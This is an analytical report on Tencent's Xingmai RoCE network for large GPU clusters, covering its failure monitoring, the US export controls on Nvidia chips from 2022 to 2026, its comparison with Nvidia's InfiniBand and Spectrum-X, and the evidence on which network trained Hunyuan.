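Tencent began deploying this infrastructure in July 2023. Meng and colleagues report that the company had connected 128,000 GPUs in two Pods and was extending the network to 512,000. These figures probably date from early 2025, since they say the network had been in production for a little over 18 months. Two full Pods hold 131,072 GPUs, or "128K", so the 128,000 figure may be their combined capacity rather than an exact count.

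This supports the 2024 claim that Xingmai can connect more than 100,000 GPUs. The infrastructure serves several customers and runs finished models as well as training new ones, so the GPUs were not necessarily all used for one model.

Tencent is also linking data centres that are hundreds of kilometres apart. Long-distance fibre is expensive (Tencent paid about $250,000 to rent 300 kilometres for a year), so these links have much less bandwidth than the network inside each site. The engineers tested how this affects training with pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers of a model on different GPUs and sends relatively little data between them. Training did not slow down when the links between sites had an eighth of the bandwidth inside them. When they had one thirty-second, training speed fell by 4.6%.

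The cluster may have grown since. Tencent engineers had a paper at SIGCOMM in August 2026, *Pegasus*, about a network for "bare-metal" AI clouds, in which customers rent whole physical servers. The University of Mauritius schedule lists seven authors who also worked on *Astral*, but the title doesn't show whether Pegasus is a successor to Xingmai, part of it or a separate network.

### Failures and how engineers find them

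Meng and colleagues attribute only 2% of the failures in Tencent's clusters to GPU hardware. The servers' software environment and configuration account for 32%, NIC errors for 15%, customers' code for 14% and misconfigured switches for 14%. Network problems, including those with NICs, switches, fibres, wiring and unstable links, account for almost half of all failures.

Two-thirds of failures stop the job, usually with an error message. Jobs that hang (17%) or slow down (13%) are harder to diagnose because often no component reports an error. Tencent's monitoring system compares the machines in a job to find any that lag behind the rest. If communication is the problem, it traces the paths of the affected connections. When several connections fail together, the fault is probably where their paths cross.

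According to Meng and colleagues, this system reduced the average time to locate a failure "from days to minutes", by a factor of up to 25. These two descriptions are barely consistent, since a 25th of one day is about 58 minutes. The factor was up to 25 for hangs, up to 12 for jobs that stop, and nearly 5 for slowdowns. These figures cover only the time to find a fault, and repairing it takes longer.

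Many faults arise before a job starts. Technicians made many wiring mistakes while building the network, and customers' servers had inconsistent settings and driver versions. Tencent now checks the wiring and server configurations automatically before handing servers over.

The worst incident that Meng and colleagues describe began with a fault in one machine's PCIe connection, which carries data between the NIC and the rest of the server. The machine could no longer take in data at full speed, so it sent pause frames, and the congestion spread through the network. Several customers were training models at the time, and training efficiency across the cluster fell by half. The monitoring system identified the congested machine but could not detect the PCIe fault, which engineers took several hours to find. Tencent has since added PCIe checks to the system.

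## Xingmai, InfiniBand and Nvidia under export controls, 2022 to 2026

### What the US rules restricted

US export rules determined which GPUs Tencent could buy while it was building Xingmai. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses exports, issued the first, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and items for supercomputers.

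A chip needed a licence for China if it could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, excluding memory (ArentFox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022), and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions for export controls, so Nvidia made the A800, which has the same arithmetic speed but a slower NVLink. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

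| Chip | BF16 speed (trillion operations per second) | Score | NVLink (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 |

The 2022 bandwidth limit therefore affected the links inside a server, which Xingmai does not provide. An H800 server could still have eight 400-gigabit NICs.

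A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the first rule and replaced this test. According to a BIS summary, interconnect bandwidth no longer counted. Either a high performance score or a high "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area, was now enough alone to restrict a chip. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the density test should stop companies from combining many small chips to get round the limit.

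The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800, so the new rule covered them. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, restored full NVLink speed but has only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed. Its score of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold for one of the rule's notification requirements for weaker chips.

### Were switches and NICs controlled?

The GPU thresholds did not cover ordinary switches and NICs. The 2022 bandwidth limit applied only to chips that also met the performance condition, and a switch chip does very little of the arithmetic that the performance score measures. A 51.2-terabit switch chip, the kind Xingmai uses, was therefore not covered, even though it moves 6,400 gigabytes per second in each direction, more than ten times the limit.

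Large switch chips could fall under weaker controls. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* lists a lower category for chips with a transfer rate of at least 150 gigabytes per second, which a large switch chip exceeds. Exporting chips in this category to a civilian buyer in China does not normally require a licence. Equipment in category 5A992, which includes many products with encryption, needed a licence only if it reached the GPU thresholds.

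The main exception was for supercomputers, which the 2022 rule defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) in double precision or 200 in single precision within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H800s reach the single-precision figure, so a densely packed AI cluster might count as a supercomputer, and its network parts could then need a licence too. Otherwise, the rules did not prevent Tencent from buying InfiniBand.

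### Chip sales in late 2026

According to Yicai Global's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China*, the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, and in July Nvidia said it expected to resume sales. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the US approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. Tencent's allotment would be enough to fill more than two Xingmai Pods. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark these chips "Approved, not shipped".

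Far fewer seem to have arrived, because Beijing restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Ten thousand GPUs fill about ten of the 64 blocks in a Pod. Nvidia said on November 17, 2026 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to ship more.

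Two days later, a US rule restricted the main alternative, renting chips abroad. The rule requires data centres to have a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the export controls.

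### Why Tencent chose Ethernet

Lu attributes Tencent's choice to InfiniBand's higher cost and to the supply risk of relying on a technology whose market Nvidia dominates. Lu gives no prices, so the size of the saving is unknown. The supply argument is easier to assess. Several companies make Ethernet switch chips, while InfiniBand buyers have had little choice but Nvidia since it bought Mellanox, the main manufacturer, in 2020.

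That purchase also gave China some leverage over Nvidia, because China's market regulator approved it on several conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying GPUs and Mellanox equipment to Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the antimonopoly law and the conditions of the approval, without specifying which conditions, and said it would investigate further. US export rules make the supply condition hard to meet in full, so a Chinese company that depends on Nvidia's networks is exposed to decisions by both governments.

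Tencent chose Ethernet before most of these events. It began developing Xingmai in 2022, and Lu reports that its AI infrastructure used RoCE from the outset. The later restrictions strengthened the case for Ethernet but cannot have been the original reason for choosing it.

### Can a bigger network make up for weaker GPUs?

Meng and colleagues argue that export controls made a very large network necessary. They write that GPUs sold to China are much slower, so Tencent could compete only by building a network for at least half a million "low-tier" GPUs. They also cite Tencent's 1.4 billion active users and a language model with over a trillion parameters.

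This argument fits the H20 better than the chips Tencent had when it began deploying the network in July 2023. Its newest GPU then was the H800, which does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. The large gap in speed appeared only after the October 2023 rule.

One H800 has the computing power of 989/148 = 6.7 H20s, so replacing 10,000 H800s takes about 67,000 H20s, slightly more than a full Pod. If the H20 cluster processes the same batch, each H20 gets a smaller share and finishes it in about the time an H800 would take for its larger share. But the volume of gradients each GPU exchanges in data parallelism does not shrink as GPUs are added, so the network has to deliver the same performance to each of 6.7 times as many GPUs.

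A network that does this can turn many slow GPUs into a useful training system. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model is an example: Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, found that its documentation names the H20 as the training chip. (They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is far too high for arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* says the H200, which is close to the H100, is about six times as fast as the H20.)

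But a network cannot make the GPUs faster. If they spend 6% of each step waiting, eliminating the wait multiplies output by 1/0.94, a gain of 6.4%, far short of 6.7-fold. The larger cluster also needs more NICs, cables and power, and it has more failures. At Tencent's reported rate of 0.16 failures a day per thousand GPUs, 10,000 GPUs would have 1.6 failures a day and 67,000 would have almost 11.

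Faster chips would put more load on each connection. Suppose a job on H20s spends 6% of each step waiting for the network, and Tencent replaces them with the same number of H200s. Computation falls from 94% of the original step time to 14%, while the wait stays at 6%, so waiting takes up 30% of the new, shorter step. The true share would probably be higher, because there is less computation to overlap with the transfers. Xingmai's 400 gigabits per second per GPU is therefore generous for an H20 but could be a serious constraint for an H200.

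Meng and colleagues used Seer, Tencent's forecasting software, to estimate the effect of connecting more GPUs through faster direct links, as NVLink does inside a server. They found that their mixture-of-experts model would gain more than GPT-3, because it relies more on all-to-all communication.

### How Xingmai compares with Nvidia's networks

Nvidia sells both InfiniBand and Spectrum-X. Spectrum-X is an Ethernet system that combines Nvidia's switches and NICs. The table compares Xingmai's published design with Nvidia's products for the same generation of GPUs.

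| | Xingmai | Nvidia InfiniBand (Quantum-2) | Nvidia Spectrum-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandwidth per GPU | 400 gigabits per second | 400 gigabits per second | 400 gigabits per second |
| Load balancing | One path per flow, which a controller can change | Switches can choose a path for each packet | Switches choose a path for each packet, and NICs handle the reordering |
| Ports per switch, at 400 gigabits | 128 | 64 | 128 |
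| GPUs in a three-level fat tree | 524,288 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| Largest reported use | 128,000 GPUs connected (Tencent) | 24,576 GPUs in one Meta cluster | 100,000 GPUs at xAI (Nvidia) |

Nvidia has since doubled the bandwidth to 800 gigabits per second. Its newer InfiniBand switches have 144 ports at that speed, and Spectrum-X also supports it for each GPU. Tencent has not published an 800-gigabit version of Xingmai.

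Xingmai can scale further than Quantum-2 mainly because its switches have twice as many ports, but Spectrum-X switches have as many as Xingmai's. An InfiniBand subnet is also limited to about 48,000 addresses, so a larger network needs routers between subnets.

**Latency.** InfiniBand switches usually forward packets faster than large Ethernet switches, by perhaps half a microsecond. An AllReduce in a single ring of 8,000 GPUs takes about 16,000 steps, and if each step crosses three switches, the difference adds up to 24 milliseconds. That is 6% of the 0.4 seconds it takes to transfer 20 gigabytes, and communication libraries can reduce the added delay by using trees or smaller rings. Congestion can add much more delay. In the slow Tencent job described earlier, it added well over 100 microseconds at each of two hops. Latency matters more for small messages, such as those a model exchanges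 while generating text.

Nvidia's designs have their clearest advantage in load balancing, since they can avoid many collisions that Xingmai corrects only after a queue has formed. Nvidia says Spectrum-X achieved 95% of the possible throughput in xAI's Colossus cluster, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. The gap between Spectrum-X and Xingmai is probably smaller, since these are the vendor's figures and Xingmai is not standard Ethernet. However, Tencent could not simply copy Nvidia's approach, because some NICs, including Nvidia's own ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3, cannot fully handle out-of-order packets, according to Meng and colleagues.

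A full three-level Xingmai cluster has one switch for every 25.6 GPUs, while a Quantum-2 fat tree needs one for every 12.8. Halving the number of switches should save money on equipment and cabling, but Tencent has not published what it pays for either kind of switch, so its claim that Ethernet costs less remains untested.

Neither Tencent nor Nvidia appears to have published a test comparing the same training job on Xingmai and an Nvidia network. The closest comparison comes from Meta, which built two clusters of 24,576 H100s in 2024, one with RoCE and one with InfiniBand. After a lot of tuning, the two performed equally well, and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on the RoCE cluster. This is good evidence that a well-tuned RoCE network can match InfiniBand at that scale, but Meta's network differs from Tencent's.

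### The DeepEP improvements

Tencent's work on DeepEP gives another partial comparison. DeepEP is a library for all-to-all communication in mixture-of-experts models, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in February 2025. DeepSeek designed it for InfiniBand, and Lu reports that it ran poorly on RoCE. TechNode describes two problems that Tencent found:

- DeepEP did not make full use of NICs with two ports, which Xingmai's servers have.
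- The server's main processor controlled the transfers, which added delay. Tencent changed the software so that GPUs could manage RDMA themselves.

Tencent's changes made DeepEP 100% faster on RoCE and 30% faster on InfiniBand, according to its own benchmarks. The second port may explain much of the difference. If removing the processor's delay made DeepEP 30% faster on both networks, better use of the ports would account for a further 1.54-fold speedup on RoCE (2/1.3).

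Each percentage compares a network with its own earlier performance, so RoCE would have caught up with InfiniBand only if it had started at 65% or more of InfiniBand's speed (1.3/2). Still, the gains show that poor performance on RoCE can come from the software rather than the network. Tencent contributed the changes to the open-source project, so its competitors can use them too.

### Did Tencent train Hunyuan on InfiniBand?

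Gupta and colleagues concluded that Tencent used InfiniBand, which would be awkward for a company that promotes its own Ethernet network. They based this on the Hunyuan-Large training script, which contains NCCL settings such as NCCL_IB_DISABLE and NCCL_IB_HCA, and they read "IB" as InfiniBand.

Despite the "IB" in their names, NCCL_IB_DISABLE and NCCL_IB_HCA apply to both InfiniBand and RoCE. Nvidia's NCCL documentation describes NCCL_IB_DISABLE as a switch for the "IB/RoCE" transport, so setting it to 0 allows either network. NCCL_IB_HCA selects RDMA adapters on either one. Gupta and colleagues themselves note that GPUDirect RDMA also works over Ethernet.

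Other details in the script suggest that the network is RoCE. Gupta and colleagues report that the script uses bonded network interfaces, in which two ports act as one. Bonding RDMA ports this way is an Ethernet technique, and it matches Xingmai's two-port NICs. The script also sets a traffic class, which RoCE networks commonly use to put training data in the queue that PFC protects. Neither detail is conclusive, but together with Tencent's account of its infrastructure they make RoCE the more likely network.

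### How much of Xingmai is Tencent's own?

Tencent designed Xingmai's layout, controller and monitoring system, and built TCCL by extending Nvidia's open-source code. Much of the rest comes from suppliers. Meng and colleagues name three Nvidia NICs (ConnectX-6, ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3) and mention Nvidia's drivers and NCCL in their accounts of faults. Choosing Ethernet gave Tencent more choice of switches, but it still relied on Nvidia for NICs as well as GPUs.

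Meng and colleagues do not name the maker of the switch chips, but they say a "switch vendor" provided the hash function that the controller simulates. Tencent therefore relies on an outside company for a central part of its traffic control. When deployment began in 2023, the main 51.2-terabit chips came from the US companies Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco. Broadcom is the most likely supplier because in 2022 it announced a partnership with Tencent on a different kind of switch, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

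### Chinese chips and a Chinese alternative to InfiniBand

Tencent Cloud said in September 2025 that it was compatible with all major Chinese-made AI chips. It did not say how many of these chips it had installed or how many of them Xingmai connected. Ethernet should make adopting them easier, because Xingmai's switches can carry RoCE traffic from any server with suitable NICs.

The software is harder to move to other chips because TCCL builds on NCCL, which works only with Nvidia GPUs. Other chips need a different library or a substantial rewrite. Xingmai's layout also relies on NVLink to carry traffic between rails inside the server. With a Chinese chip that has slower links inside the server, this would help less, and more traffic might have to cross the core switches.

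Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, has taken a different approach with scaleFabric, a network that resembles InfiniBand and uses Chinese NICs and switch chips. In December 2025 Sugon presented it in a system of 10,240 AI accelerators. The company claims 400 gigabits per second per port, latency below one microsecond, a network cost 30% lower than InfiniBand's and a design limit of more than 100,000 accelerators. If scaleFabric performs as Sugon claims, Chinese companies could have an InfiniBand-like network without Nvidia's hardware, and supply risk would no longer be a reason to prefer Ethernet.
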